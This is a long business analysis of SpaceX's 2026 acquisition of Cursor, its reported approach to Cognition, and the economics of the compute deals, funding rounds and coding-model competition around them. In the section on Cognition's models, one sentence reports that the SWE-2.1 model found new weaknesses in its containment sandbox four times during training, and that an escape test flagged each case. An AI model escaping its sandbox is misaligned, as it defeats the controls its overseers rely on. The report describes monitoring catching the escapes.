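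The compute probably did more to secure the option, because Cursor's other investors couldn't offer GPUs on that scale. The promise of $10 billion if SpaceX walked away must have helped too, and the published terms don't show which mattered more to Cursor's owners. The most defensible version of RuntimeWire's claim is that compute helped SpaceX get the first chance to buy.

### Whether SpaceX needed to own its distribution

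Grok's history is a good argument for ownership. *A $10 Billion Call Option* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that weekly usage of Grok models on OpenRouter, a service through which developers can reach models from many companies, grew to nearly 6 trillion tokens between August and November 2025. By April 2026 it had fallen to 0.6 trillion as developers moved to competing models. Developers can switch models on such a service with very little effort, so SpaceX's AI division kept users only as long as they preferred Grok.

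Tunguz, a venture investor, argued on the day of the April announcement that success in coding requires compute, models and distribution, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had all three. SpaceX had the compute, while Cursor had the distribution. Asplund sees the Cursor purchase as SpaceX applying its rocket strategy to AI by owning everything from the data centre to the product. Reaching orbit cost $10,000 per kilogram on SpaceX's first rocket, and the company has lowered that cost partly by making its own engines and other parts. Its target for Starship is $10 to $100 per kilogram.

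The comparison with rockets works only if Cursor's users accept SpaceX's models. Cursor was spending roughly $1.20 for each dollar of sales. As a hypothetical example, suppose 80 cents of that went to outside model companies. If half of the work moved to SpaceX's own models, and these cost half as much to run, Cursor would save 20 cents and break even. If users insisted on Claude, SpaceX would save nothing, and the business it bought would keep paying SpaceX's competitors.

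In April, PitchBook considered Cursor's freedom to offer whichever model worked best to be the company's strongest protection against competitors, and expected SpaceX to alienate some users by pushing them towards Grok. Customers can switch editors as well as models, although switching editors takes more effort, especially for a large company that has set up its security rules and billing around one product.

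SpaceX could also have tried to get distribution by contract. Cursor might have agreed to make Grok its default model in exchange for cheap compute. The cloud companies in the FTC's study made broadly similar deals in the opposite direction, since they owned the route to customers and the AI developers wanted to use it. The best defense of RuntimeWire's argument is that a contract expires. Cursor could have dropped Grok when a better model appeared, as OpenRouter's users did, whereas an owner controls the default model, the price and the product's design for as long as it keeps the company.

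SpaceX doesn't always favour its own models in products it owns. Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, reported in October that SpaceX's Grok Bot would use models from three other companies. Musk explained that it would use "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome". If SpaceX applied the same rule to Cursor, it could keep Cursor's customers, but it would gain less of the control over model choice that makes ownership more valuable than a contract.

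### Whether SpaceX needed to own its source of data

SpaceX used Cursor's data to train Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 before it owned the company. Similarly, the FTC found that in the earlier partnerships, at least one cloud company had access to the outputs of models made by a partner it didn't own, and planned to train its own models on them. The most serious objection to the claim about data is that SpaceX seems to have got what it wanted under a contract.

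The reply is that the supply contract was unusual because Cursor knew SpaceX would probably buy it within months, or else owe it $10 billion. A company that expected to remain independent might well have refused to give a competitor so much data, or charged far more for it. On this view, SpaceX received the data early because it was likely to own Cursor soon.

Ownership also lets SpaceX stop Cursor from supplying competitors, set the terms for future users and redesign the product to collect more useful feedback. The claim that ownership improves the terms seems right, though the two Grok models show that SpaceX could make a good start without it.

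### One purchase and one disputed report

RuntimeWire's claim of a general strategy depends on the reported approach to Cognition, which anonymous sources described and both chief executives denied. Without it, the only evidence is the completed purchase of Cursor, which could have been either part of a strategy or a one-off opportunity.

Even if Bloomberg's report was entirely correct, the order of events differs from the Cursor case. SpaceX first supplied Cursor with compute, in a deal that included an option to buy the company, and bought it later. With Cognition, SpaceX reportedly raised the idea of buying the company when compute was at most under discussion. That order is odd if SpaceX was using compute to gain ownership.

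One possible reply is that SpaceX may have offered compute as part of the proposed purchase, since none of the accounts gives its terms. Another comes from The Next Web, which pointed out that if Cognition rented SpaceX's GPUs, it would depend on the infrastructure of a buyer it had refused. SpaceX could then propose a purchase again from a stronger position.

The strength of that position would depend on the contract and the chips. According to the FTC's report, software for one type of AI chip may not work on another, and customers can use the chips designed by Amazon, Google and Microsoft only through those companies. SpaceX's data centres mostly contain Nvidia GPUs, which many other companies rent out, so Cognition could probably move its work without rewriting much software, provided it could find free capacity elsewhere. A rental on terms like Reflection's, with a short notice period,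 would give SpaceX some influence but little path to ownership.

INDmoney, an investment platform, argued after Bloomberg's report that a compute partnership with Cognition might be worth more to SpaceX than a takeover. If SpaceX's managers agreed, the compute discussions would be an alternative to buying Cognition rather than a step towards it.

### How cloud companies had exchanged compute for influence

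Microsoft, Amazon and Google had already made this kind of exchange by investing in AI developers that needed their data centres. The FTC's January 2025 report describes how the arrangements worked at the time.

| Partnership | Investment reported by January 2025 | Cloud spending promised in return |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to the last $4 billion |
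| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The FTC's staff called the main mechanism "circular spending". Amazon's first $4 billion investment in Anthropic came with a contract committing Anthropic to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. The cash Amazon paid for its stake was due to come back as payment for compute, so Amazon was in effect exchanging compute for part of Anthropic. If supplying that compute cost Amazon, say, $3 billion, the stake cost it $3 billion instead of $4 billion.

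Besides shares, some of the cloud companies gained access to their partners' models and training methods. At least one partnership allowed the companies to place engineers in each other's teams, and one company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Another saw its partnership as a bridge until its own model became competitive. The FTC also quoted a cloud company that planned to learn "the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models" from its partner. SpaceX wanted something very similar from Cursor, whose staff knew how to train coding models when SpaceX's own AI division was struggling to do so.

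Some of the documents noted that a cloud company might eventually buy its partner outright, while others were less favourable to the idea. None of the three partnerships had led to a purchase. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. The cloud companies had influence mainly because the developers needed their compute. SpaceX went further with Cursor, moving from a compute contract to full ownership in less than four months.

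The FTC staff had documents only up to September 2024, removed many details from their report to protect trade secrets, and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. According to the FTC, all five commissioners voted to let the staff publish the report, though two partly dissented. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance was uncertain under the Trump administration, which took office days after its release.

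The partnerships have also changed since then. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft are now subject to a total cap. Microsoft kept a 27% stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

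Amazon's arrangements were larger and less exclusive. In 2026 it announced that it would invest another $5 billion in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more later, and provide up to 5 gigawatts of capacity on its own chips. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. GeekWire noted that Amazon had made a similar deal with OpenAI two months earlier, investing $50 billion alongside a $100 billion cloud contract. Anthropic then rented GPUs from SpaceX as well.

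This history partly supports RuntimeWire's argument, since owners of scarce compute have repeatedly asked for more than rent. It gives less support to the idea that supplying compute leads to control of the customer, because OpenAI and Anthropic grew quickly, found more suppliers and obtained looser terms. Cursor might have done the same if its owners had accepted the $2 billion funding round, though it had less money than either company and bought its main input from its competitors.

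### Catching up in coding and business sales

The strongest rival explanation is that SpaceX was behind and bought Cursor to help it catch up. Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (2026) reports that Musk, in his first address to Cursor's staff, said he wasn't used to losing and that Grok desperately needed to catch up. The article relays The Information's account, which came from five anonymous insiders.

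SpaceX had a lot of catching up to do in AI coding. Grok 4.3 ranked 33rd on a coding test run by the benchmarking company Vals AI, according to International Business Times' *10 Reasons Why SpaceX Spent $60 Billion to Acquire AI Coding Startup*. Gizmodo mentions a Bloomberg report that employees of the AI division who liked to code with AI often used Claude.

The Next Web applied this explanation to Cognition. SpaceX's AI division had trailed its competitors in selling to businesses, while Devin's customers included Mercedes-Benz and GE Aerospace. Musk had told staff that AI would bring in more revenue than rockets by September. The Next Web wrote that this target required business customers.

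SpaceX seems to have met that target in another way. The AI division brought in just over half of revenue in the third quarter, but about two-thirds of that was apparently rent from Anthropic. SpaceX could therefore raise its AI revenue quickly without selling coding tools. It would still need Cursor, or a company like it, to earn income that didn't depend on a competitor renewing a lease.

The view that SpaceX was trying to catch up is compatible with most of RuntimeWire's argument. It explains why SpaceX wanted Cursor, and compute may explain how SpaceX got the option. The two explanations differ over Cognition, because a company trying to improve its business sales would want Cognition's customers whether or not Cognition needed GPUs.

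### The price of SpaceX's shares

SpaceX may also have bought Cursor because it could pay in highly valued shares. Asplund calculated that the $60 billion was about 5% of SpaceX's value when the company announced the option and about 2% when it signed the merger agreement in June, after its shares had soared. Managers who believe their company's shares are overpriced have good reason to exchange them for something more solid. Morningstar's analysts thought SpaceX's shares were heavily overpriced.

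But SpaceX agreed to the price in April, before its shares had a market price. The shares had fallen by the August closing, so the purchase cost more than 3% of the company instead of 2%. High share prices made the deal cheaper than it had looked in April, though not as cheap as it looked in June. They also don't explain why SpaceX chose a coding company, when it could have used the same shares to buy almost any other kind of business.

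This explanation works better for the approach to Cognition, if there was one, because by then SpaceX had publicly traded shares to offer and a completed all-stock deal to copy.

### The AI story told to investors, and PitchBook's criticism

PitchBook published its criticism of the Cursor deal on 23 April, two days after the announcement. It mainly objected that SpaceX kept spending on an AI business with no clear way to match its leading competitors. By PitchBook's count, SpaceX had already paid off roughly $17.5 billion of the division's debt, on top of spending on data centres, and was now committing at least $10 billion more.

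PitchBook then compared this with SpaceX's rumoured value at listing of $2 trillion, or 125 times its 2025 revenue. PitchBook valued SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses at about $1.5 trillion and called the remaining $500 billion or so "narrative premium", which depended mostly on AI. It worried that buying Cursor would support that narrative without fixing the business behind it.

If the story was worth $500 billion, Cursor needed to add only 12% to that value to cover its $60 billion price. That makes the motive plausible, and Futurum Group took a similar view. But the deal could also damage the story. The Information wrote that the purchase complicated Musk's pitch by raising the question of what SpaceX had got for the $250 billion it paid for its AI division in February.

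PitchBook's warning about model choice was well founded, and Grok 4.6 still trailed Anthropic's models on independent coding tests in August. Its criticism of the price has held up less well. PitchBook calculated that $60 billion was 30 times Cursor's run-rate revenue of $2 billion, but that revenue had about doubled by the middle of the year.

PitchBook also expected SpaceX to buy Cursor only if the two companies trained a coding model that could rival the best. SpaceX signed the merger agreement three weeks before it released the first joint model, and completed the purchase after independent tests had shown that the model trailed the best. SpaceX may have seen encouraging results in private, but the $10 billion cost of backing out is a simpler explanation.

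PitchBook asked whether the money would be better spent on rockets and satellites. That question became less pressing once SpaceX paid in shares, since the purchase didn't take cash from Starship. PitchBook also wrote before SpaceX rented GPUs to Anthropic, so it didn't anticipate that the AI division could earn billions without catching up. Its doubts resemble Morningstar's, but the two aren't fully independent, because Morningstar owns PitchBook.

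### Staff

Newsquawk suggested that approaches like the one to Cognition could be part of a wider competition for scarce AI engineers. SpaceX needed them and had apparently tried to hire them individually. Tunguz cites a March report that Musk was recruiting senior Cursor engineers while co-founders of the AI division kept leaving.

The obvious objection is that SpaceX, at $60 billion, was paying for much more than Cursor's engineers. Google paid well over $2 billion in its deal for Windsurf's founders and technology, and a reported $2.7 billion in a similar deal with Character.AI. Newsquawk itself notes that buyers who mainly want staff usually pay far less than a company's full strategic value.

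Employees can also leave after their company is bought. The Information reported 45 departures from Cursor between April and late August, according to Gizmodo, though Cursor had hired more people than it lost. To keep the remaining employees, SpaceX replaced their unvested stock units with awards worth about $4 billion at the estimated closing price. Employees would generally have to stay to collect them.

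### Surplus compute

SpaceX may simply have had more GPUs than it could use. Grok's 90% fall on OpenRouter fits this explanation, because fewer requests meant less work for the data centres. SpaceX would have given up little by letting Cursor use some of the capacity if the chips were otherwise idle. One cloud company in the FTC's study similarly reasoned that it had little to lose from its own partnership, because it could resell the equipment or use it internally if its AI partner ran out of money.

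This argument explains the April contract much better than it explains anything that happened in August. Once Anthropic, Google and Reflection had signed their rental contracts, each GPU that SpaceX gave to a coding company was one it could have rented out for cash. If SpaceX offered compute to Cognition in the summer, it was probably because SpaceX wanted something from Cognition or Cognition was willing to pay.

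### What each explanation predicts

Several of these motives could have applied at once. In April, most of them were reasons to make the same deal, but they lead to different expectations for the months after August.

| Explanation | What SpaceX would do next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for ownership | Offer GPUs to other coding companies in exchange for stakes or purchase options | New coding customers pay only cash |
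| Catching up in business sales | Sell Grok through Cursor's business accounts and look for other companies with large customers | SpaceX neglects those accounts or accepts a heavy loss of customers |
| Highly valued shares | Make more all-stock purchases, in several industries, while its share price is high | It keeps buying at the same pace after a large fall in the price |
| The story told to investors | Give Cursor a prominent place in its results and announcements | It stops publicising Cursor while investors still care about AI |
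| Staff | Move Cursor's engineers to Grok and spend heavily to keep them | It lets key engineers leave without replacing them |
| Surplus compute | Make fewer deals like Cursor's as rentals fill its data centres | It gives GPUs to coding companies while paying customers are waiting |

Cognition is the clearest test of RuntimeWire's argument. If Cognition accepted SpaceX's GPUs along with a purchase option, the Cursor deal would start to look like a model for others. If Cognition rented the GPUs for cash, the arrangement would be much like the one SpaceX made with Anthropic. And if Cognition could raise enough money to buy compute wherever it liked, it could get most of what SpaceX had to offer and stay independent.

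## Cognition's funding and independence, May to December 2026

Cognition raised more than $6 billion in 2026, most of it after Bloomberg reported SpaceX's approach. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) announced the first of three rounds on 27 May. The second came on 8 September, 20 days after Bloomberg's report, and Cognition (2026) announced the third on 3 December.

| Announced | Raised | Lead investors | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by run-rate revenue |
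|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May | over $1 billion | Lux Capital, General Catalyst, 8VC | $26 billion | $492 million | 53 |
| 8 September | over $2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Accel | $48 billion | almost $900 million | 53 |
| 3 December | over $3 billion | Founders Fund, General Catalyst, Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures, Avenir | $78 billion | over $1.4 billion | 56 |

The September round probably wasn't a response to SpaceX. On the day of Bloomberg's report, The Next Web wrote that Cognition had already been talking to investors that month about a valuation of at least $40 billion.

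If the valuations include the new money, Cognition sold only about 11% of itself in the three rounds.

### What the price says about growth

The Next Web's *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple* (2026) pointed out that investors valued Cognition at about 53 times run-rate revenue in both May and September. It argued that buyers in a bubble usually pay more and more for the same revenue, whereas Cognition's valuation had risen in line with its revenue. The December round mostly fits this pattern. At the May ratio, Cognition would have been worth about $74 billion in December, so revenue growth accounts for about $48 billion of the $52 billion increase since May.

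A steady ratio is less reassuring than it sounds, because companies tend to grow more slowly as they get larger, and investors then pay less for each dollar of revenue. In December they paid slightly more per dollar, although the company was almost three times as large as in May. If the revenue figures date from the announcements, growth had slowed a little, from about 19% a month between May and September to about 17% a month after that.

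If investors eventually value Cognition at ten times its revenue, still a generous multiple for a software company, it would need $7.8 billion of revenue, more than five times its December run rate, to be worth $78 billion. Growing at 17% a month, it would get there in 11 months, but at 5% a month it would need almost three years.

All the revenue figures come from Cognition, which is private and doesn't have to publish accounts. The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* reported that revenue had grown from $37 million to $492 million in 12 months, a 13-fold increase. That increase includes Windsurf, which had $82 million of recurring revenue when Cognition bought it during those months. Counting Windsurf at the start as well as at the end reduces the growth to about fourfold.

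The Next Web also warned in September that Nvidia was both an investor in Cognition and a customer, which would make Cognition's revenue harder to judge. Nvidia uses Devin in chip design, but Cognition's list of more than 30 investors in the round did not include Nvidia.

### Why Cognition needed the money

In November, when Bloomberg reported that Cognition was negotiating the third round, Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry's spending, asked on X, "Why does this company need $5bn" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn*). The $5 billion was presumably the $3 billion Cognition had already raised in 2026 plus the $2 billion or more it was seeking.

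In December, Cognition said in general terms that it would spend the money on agents that work as a team of coworkers and on software security. It has not published its costs, but The Information's *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reported heavy spending alongside the growth.

If Cognition lost 20 cents on each dollar of sales from serving customers, as Cursor did, its gross loss at the December run rate would be about $280 million a year, which $6 billion would cover for two decades. Cognition must therefore be planning to spend much more on training models, staff and expansion, or have raised money because investors were offering it on good terms. The second explanation is quite plausible. *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Business Insider report in October that the company was "seriously considering" another round,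 less than two months after the last one.

Existing investors also benefited from a higher price because it raised the value of the shares they already held. Four of the five firms that led the December round had invested in September or earlier. The September round is better evidence that outsiders accepted the price, since both its lead investors were new.

*AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (Riley, 2026) recalled two earlier controversies. In 2024, a widely watched video argued that Cognition's launch demonstration had overstated what Devin achieved on a freelance job. In August 2025, three weeks after announcing the Windsurf purchase, Cognition laid off 30 people and offered about 200 others nine months' pay to leave. Those who stayed faced weeks of 80 hours or more. The 2024 criticism is a reason to treat the company's own measurements with some caution.

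The best reply to the sceptics is that customers were using Devin much more. The number of Devin's pull requests (proposed code changes) that customers merged each day rose by 95% between September and December. Cognition also reports, citing Citi's earnings call, that the bank has given Devin to 14,000 engineers and saves 30% on technology vendors.

Run-rate revenue rose by only about 56% over the same months. If most of the revenue came from Devin, Cognition was earning about 20% less for each merged change. This could reflect price competition or cheaper sessions, since Cognition said it had made them up to 40% more cost-efficient. Rojas (2026), in *Cognition raises over $3 billion, triples valuation to $78 billion*, leaves open whether the growth will last and whether competitors will reduce margins. Rojas also puts business spending on AI coding at $34 billion in 2026. Cognition's December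 run rate is about 4% of that, which leaves plenty of room to grow, but the $7.8 billion in the earlier example would be nearly a quarter.

### What Cognition would now cost SpaceX

Cognition's December valuation is 30% higher than the $60 billion SpaceX paid for Cursor. *再融200亿！全球最贵AI编程独角兽诞生，三华人创业，超越Cursor* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 智东西, calls Cognition the world's most valuable independent AI coding startup.

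Cursor had far more revenue than Cognition. SpaceX paid about 15 times Cursor's mid-2026 run rate, and at that ratio Cognition would be worth only $21 billion. Some of the gap comes from timing, because SpaceX fixed its price in April, when $60 billion was about 30 times Cursor's revenue by PitchBook's count. But that is still well below Cognition's multiple of 56. Investors may have thought Cognition was less exposed to Claude Code, or they may have had few other independent coding companies left to invest in.

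The two prices are also not directly comparable, because SpaceX paid $60 billion for all of Cursor, including control, while Cognition's new investors bought about 4% of the company at a $78 billion valuation. Nobody has offered that much for all of Cognition, and a buyer would probably have to pay more, since investors who had just bought shares at that valuation would expect a profit. SpaceX's price for Cursor was 20% above the valuation in the funding round that the purchase displaced, and the same premium would value Cognition at about $94 billion.

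| Price for Cognition | SpaceX shares needed at $135 each | Percentage of SpaceX's shares in October |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion, the minimum in the August funding talks | 296 million | 2.2% |
| $78 billion, the December valuation | 578 million | 4.3% |
| $94 billion, with a 20% premium | 693 million | 5.1% |

The $135 is SpaceX's listing price. A $94 billion cash payment would exceed what SpaceX raised in its record listing. That price is roughly double what it was when SpaceX reportedly made its approach.

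### Why Cognition offers competing models

Cognition calls itself an independent agent lab and sells Devin as model-neutral. In May it said it worked with all the main model developers so that customers would get "the best of all models available". It tests models on more than 100 categories of software engineering work and builds Devin to help customers manage their spending.

One reason to stay neutral is that the best model keeps changing. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), published in July, compared models on the main part of Cognition's FrontierCode 1.1 benchmark, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 led. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the comparison on the same part of the benchmark in *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026). A customer tied to one developer in July might have wanted to switch two months later.

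Models also have different strengths. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), from November, compares its newest model with several competitors:

| Test | SWE-2.1 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 41.3 | 28.9 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 50.0 | 38.8 | 61.5 | 65.8 |
| ProgramBench | 44.0 | 21.5 | 66.0 | 65.0 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 71.0 | 73.4 | 61.3 | 77.4 |
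| SWE Marathon 1.2 | 54.9 | 7.9 | 68.8 | 73.1 |

Grok 4.7 easily beat GPT-6.2 Sol on SWE-Atlas QA but did very badly on SWE Marathon. Grok 4.6 had scored 31.9% on an earlier version of SWE Marathon, so the new version or the way Cognition ran it may explain part of the low score. Claude Opus 5.5 came first or a close second on every test, so a customer who cared only about quality could have used it for everything that month.

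The stronger argument for mixing models is therefore cost. In November Cognition released SWE-2 Flash at a fifth of the price of its larger SWE-2. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026), the two scored almost the same on FrontierCode 2.0, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0 SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Flash 20.0%. A company with 100 tasks that cost $1 each on SWE-2 would pay $44 instead of $100 if it sent 70 routine ones to Flash at 20 cents each. Cognition also mixes models in its security product, which uses Anthropic's Mythos and similar models for deep scans and a version of its own SWE-2.1 for normal ones.

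A sale to a model developer would put this at risk even if the new owner promised to change nothing. Other developers would be supplying a competitor's subsidiary, and could raise their prices or restrict access, as Anthropic did with Windsurf. Customers such as Goldman Sachs and the US Navy might worry about who could see their code, or suspect that Devin was choosing the owner's model for the owner's benefit. FrontierCode would also lose credibility if one of the companies it ranks owned it.

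Cognition isn't entirely neutral, because it now sells its own models alongside other companies'. By May its SWE-1.6 was already the most used model in Windsurf. It offered a later model, SWE-2 Flash, free until 30 November, an advantage no outside model had. Cognition has some of the same incentive to steer customers toward its own models as SpaceX has at Cursor, though it has less to lose if they choose Claude.

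### The case for a single owner

A company that owned both the agent and its main model could sell the agent's work for less. Based on Anthropic's margins in the first half of 2026, less than 50 cents of each dollar Cognition pays for Claude may go to computing, and the rest covers Anthropic's research, other costs and profit. If Cognition spent half its revenue on Claude, common ownership could save it up to 25 cents on each dollar of sales.

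Closer integration could also improve the product. A company that owns both the model and the agent can train the model with the same tools the agent uses and draw on users' reactions for the next version, as Cursor does. Anthropic and OpenAI already develop their coding agents alongside their models.

This case is much stronger for a sale to Anthropic or OpenAI than to SpaceX. SpaceX could offer Grok at cost, but Cognition's own SWE-2.1 beat Grok 4.7 on four of the five tests in the table. Cognition reported these figures, and one of the tests is its own, but the gaps are large. SpaceX's advantage was computing power.

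### Cognition's models and where their compute comes from

Cognition trains most of its SWE models from Kimi, the open Chinese model family that Cursor also used for Composer. It built SWE-1.7 on Kimi K2.7 in July, and both SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Starting from a finished model lets Cognition avoid the largest computing expense in AI development.

Much of SWE-2's ability came from its base model, Kimi K3, which scored 44.2% on FrontierCode 1.1 before Cognition's training and 50.0% after it. Cognition reported that SWE-2 scored within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost. With further training on the same base, SWE-2.1 scored 41.3% on the newer FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 24.1% for SWE-2. Moonshot also improved Kimi, and its Kimi K3.1 beat SWE-2.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

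SWE-2.1 is also good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Four times during training, it discovered new weaknesses in the sandbox meant to contain it. Cognition had set up a test to catch escapes, and researchers responded each time.

Moonshot can't take back the models Cognition has already downloaded, but it could stop publishing new ones, and some government customers may not want Chinese models at all. Cognition gave those customers an alternative, SWE-2 Flash, which it calls "fully American". The model is built on Inkling-Small, from the US company Thinking Machines. Cognition first trained it on a few trillion tokens of articles, code and other text. This was probably cheap, because Inkling-Small uses only 12 billion of its 276 billion parameters at a time. By a common rule of thumb, a single run of that size takes a few hundred thousand GPU-hours at most, which would cost one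 to two million dollars at the price Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in June. Experiments and reinforcement learning would have added to the cost.

Cognition could also spread its training over several data centres. Pan and colleagues trained SWE-1.7 on clusters across three continents. In reinforcement learning, separate clusters can attempt tasks independently as long as they regularly receive the updated model. A company that trains this way can rent capacity from several suppliers and has less need for a single huge site like Colossus.

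Cerebras, a chip company whose systems generate text unusually fast, is the only supplier that Cognition names for running its models. SWE-1.7 ran on its systems at about 1,000 tokens a second, and Cerebras also runs the fast version of SWE-2.1. Cognition does not say who owns the clusters on three continents.

### No public agreement with SpaceX

By early December, neither company had announced an agreement on Grok or on Cognition's use of SpaceX's compute. Cognition's funding announcements in September and December mention neither SpaceX nor any compute supplier. Cognition's model announcements include Grok among the competitors in their benchmark results.

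A private agreement remains possible. Cognition could be renting some of SpaceX's GPUs without disclosing it, and a contract of ordinary size would be too small to stand out in SpaceX's accounts. Cognition could also offer Grok in Devin on the same terms as any other customer. That would fit Musk's August statement that the companies had discussed only how well Grok worked for Cognition.

By December, Cognition had little reason to trade ownership for compute. The $3 billion it raised that month would be enough to rent about 65,000 GPUs for a year at Anthropic's June price, from SpaceX or any other company with spare chips.

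## Cursor inside SpaceX, August to December 2026

On 20 October 2026 SpaceX published its third-quarter results, the first to include Cursor. They cover only 48 days of ownership, from the closing on 14 August to the end of September. The AI division's revenue nearly tripled from the previous quarter, to $7.56 billion. Most of that revenue was rent from other AI companies, and Cursor probably accounted for 7% to 15% of the total.

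### The AI division's third-quarter revenue

EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that SpaceX splits the division's revenue into advertising ($538 million) and "solutions and infrastructure" ($7.022 billion). The second category combines GPU rentals with sales of Grok and Cursor. The rental contracts and Cursor's earlier revenue allow a rough breakdown:

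| Source of revenue | Third quarter | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5.03 billion | "Customer B" in SpaceX's report |
| Reflection AI | $0.45 billion | Three months at the contract price |
| Advertising | $0.54 billion | SpaceX's report |
| Cursor | about $0.53 billion | 48 days at $4 billion a year |
| Everything else, including Grok | about $1.02 billion | Remainder |

The Cursor figure assumes its sales stayed at their mid-2026 pace, but a comparison with the second quarter suggests they may have been higher. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the division's $2.56 billion that quarter, which leaves $0.96 billion for Grok, advertising and everything else. In the third quarter, the same items plus Cursor brought in about $2.08 billion, or $1.12 billion more. If Cursor supplied the whole increase, its run-rate revenue would have been about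 $8.5 billion, more than double the mid-2026 figure. That is unlikely, because SpaceX also credited greater adoption of Grok, and Google may have started paying its lower early fee before October.

GPU rentals rose from about 63% of the division's revenue in the second quarter to at least 72% in the third, even though SpaceX bought a large software business that quarter. The Reuters article *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, published by KSL, compares the division to a cloud provider rather than an AI lab.

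Cursor could still matter more than its share of revenue suggests. Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argued two days after the results that the AI boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology sector to pay for AI. Anthropic's rent depends on its own customers continuing to pay. Cursor gives SpaceX some of those customers directly, although SpaceX's report doesn't identify its cloud customers' industries or show how much AI revenue comes from outside the technology sector.

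### Whether AI earned more than rockets

Taken literally, Musk's target of earning more from AI than from rockets by September was easy to meet, because AI was already earning far more in the second quarter. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) put the space business's revenue, which includes launches, at $962 million that quarter, well under half of the AI division's. In the third quarter, AI earned more than four times as much as the space business, and about $540 million more than rockets and the Starlink satellite business combined.

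Without the rent from Anthropic and Reflection, the AI division would have earned about $2.08 billion, much closer to the space business's $1.77 billion. If Cursor contributed $530 million of that, the rest, including Grok and advertising, came to about $1.55 billion, slightly less than the space business.

Even this comparison slightly understates the rocket business. SpaceX made 35 launches in the quarter, but 23 were for its own purposes, mainly to put up Starlink satellites. Customers pay for those launches indirectly, through internet subscriptions, so the money doesn't appear as revenue for the space business.

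SpaceX had a much harder target for December, a run rate of $100 billion for the whole company. In August its finance chief, Bret Johnson, said that cloud contracts and the pending Cursor purchase had put this within reach, according to Fortune (2026). At $4 billion a year, Cursor would supply only 4% of it. The known contracts get SpaceX most of the way:

| Part of December revenue | Amount per month |
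|---|---|
| All of SpaceX, third-quarter average | $4.86 billion |
| Increase in Anthropic's fee | $1.42 billion |
| Google's full fee | $0.92 billion |
| Cursor for a whole month instead of part of a quarter | $0.16 billion |
| Total | $7.36 billion |

That is about $88 billion a year, counting Google's fee as entirely new. The total is slightly too high if Google paid anything in the third quarter. Monthly revenue from Starlink and SpaceX's other connectivity services rose by about $320 million between the second and third quarters, and another increase of that size would bring the run rate to $92 billion. SpaceX would still need about $650 million more a month from new customers, faster growth at Cursor or more Grok sales.

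### What Cursor does to SpaceX's profits

SpaceX's operating profit for the third quarter was $2.79 billion. Connectivity earned $2.37 billion of that, so the AI and space businesses together made about $0.4 billion, assuming SpaceX assigns all its costs to the three businesses. SpaceX was still spending heavily on its Starship rocket, so the AI division probably made an operating profit, after losing $1.26 billion in the second quarter.

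Cursor almost certainly didn't cause this improvement. If it still spent $1.20 serving customers for each dollar of sales, it lost about $100 million in its 48 days at SpaceX, not counting research and other staff costs.

The purchase also adds accounting costs, which depend on how SpaceX divides the price between goodwill and identifiable assets such as software, customer relationships and the brand. Neither Gerut nor EconoTimes reports the final split.

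The split matters because US accounting rules treat the two parts differently. If SpaceX assigned $12 billion to Cursor's software, customers and brand, and expected them to last six years on average, it would charge $2 billion a year against its profits, or about $260 million for the 48 days. Goodwill has no annual charge. A company records a loss on it only when the business it belongs to is worth less than its value on the books.

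A large write-down of Cursor's goodwill would suggest that SpaceX had overpaid. But no write-down would be weak evidence that the purchase had worked, because companies test goodwill for a whole business unit. If SpaceX puts Cursor in the same unit as its GPU rentals, Anthropic's rent could prevent a write-down even if developers were abandoning Cursor.

Another cost is the roughly $4 billion of replacement stock awards for Cursor's staff. US accounting rules treat the part of an award that pays for work after a merger as an employee expense rather than as part of the purchase price. If nearly all of the $4 billion fell into that category, and employees earned it evenly over four years, SpaceX would record an expense of about $1 billion a year.

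Investors who look only at adjusted earnings will miss this expense. *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports earnings of 45 cents a share before stock compensation and certain other costs, and 35 cents after them.

### From Cursor to Grok Build

SpaceX had changed Cursor's name to Grok Build by 1 December, according to Ehsan. Developers can infer from the new name which company's models to expect. In June, ABI Research had said that one of Cursor's advantages over Claude Code and Codex, along with its own Composer models, was that users could choose models from different companies.

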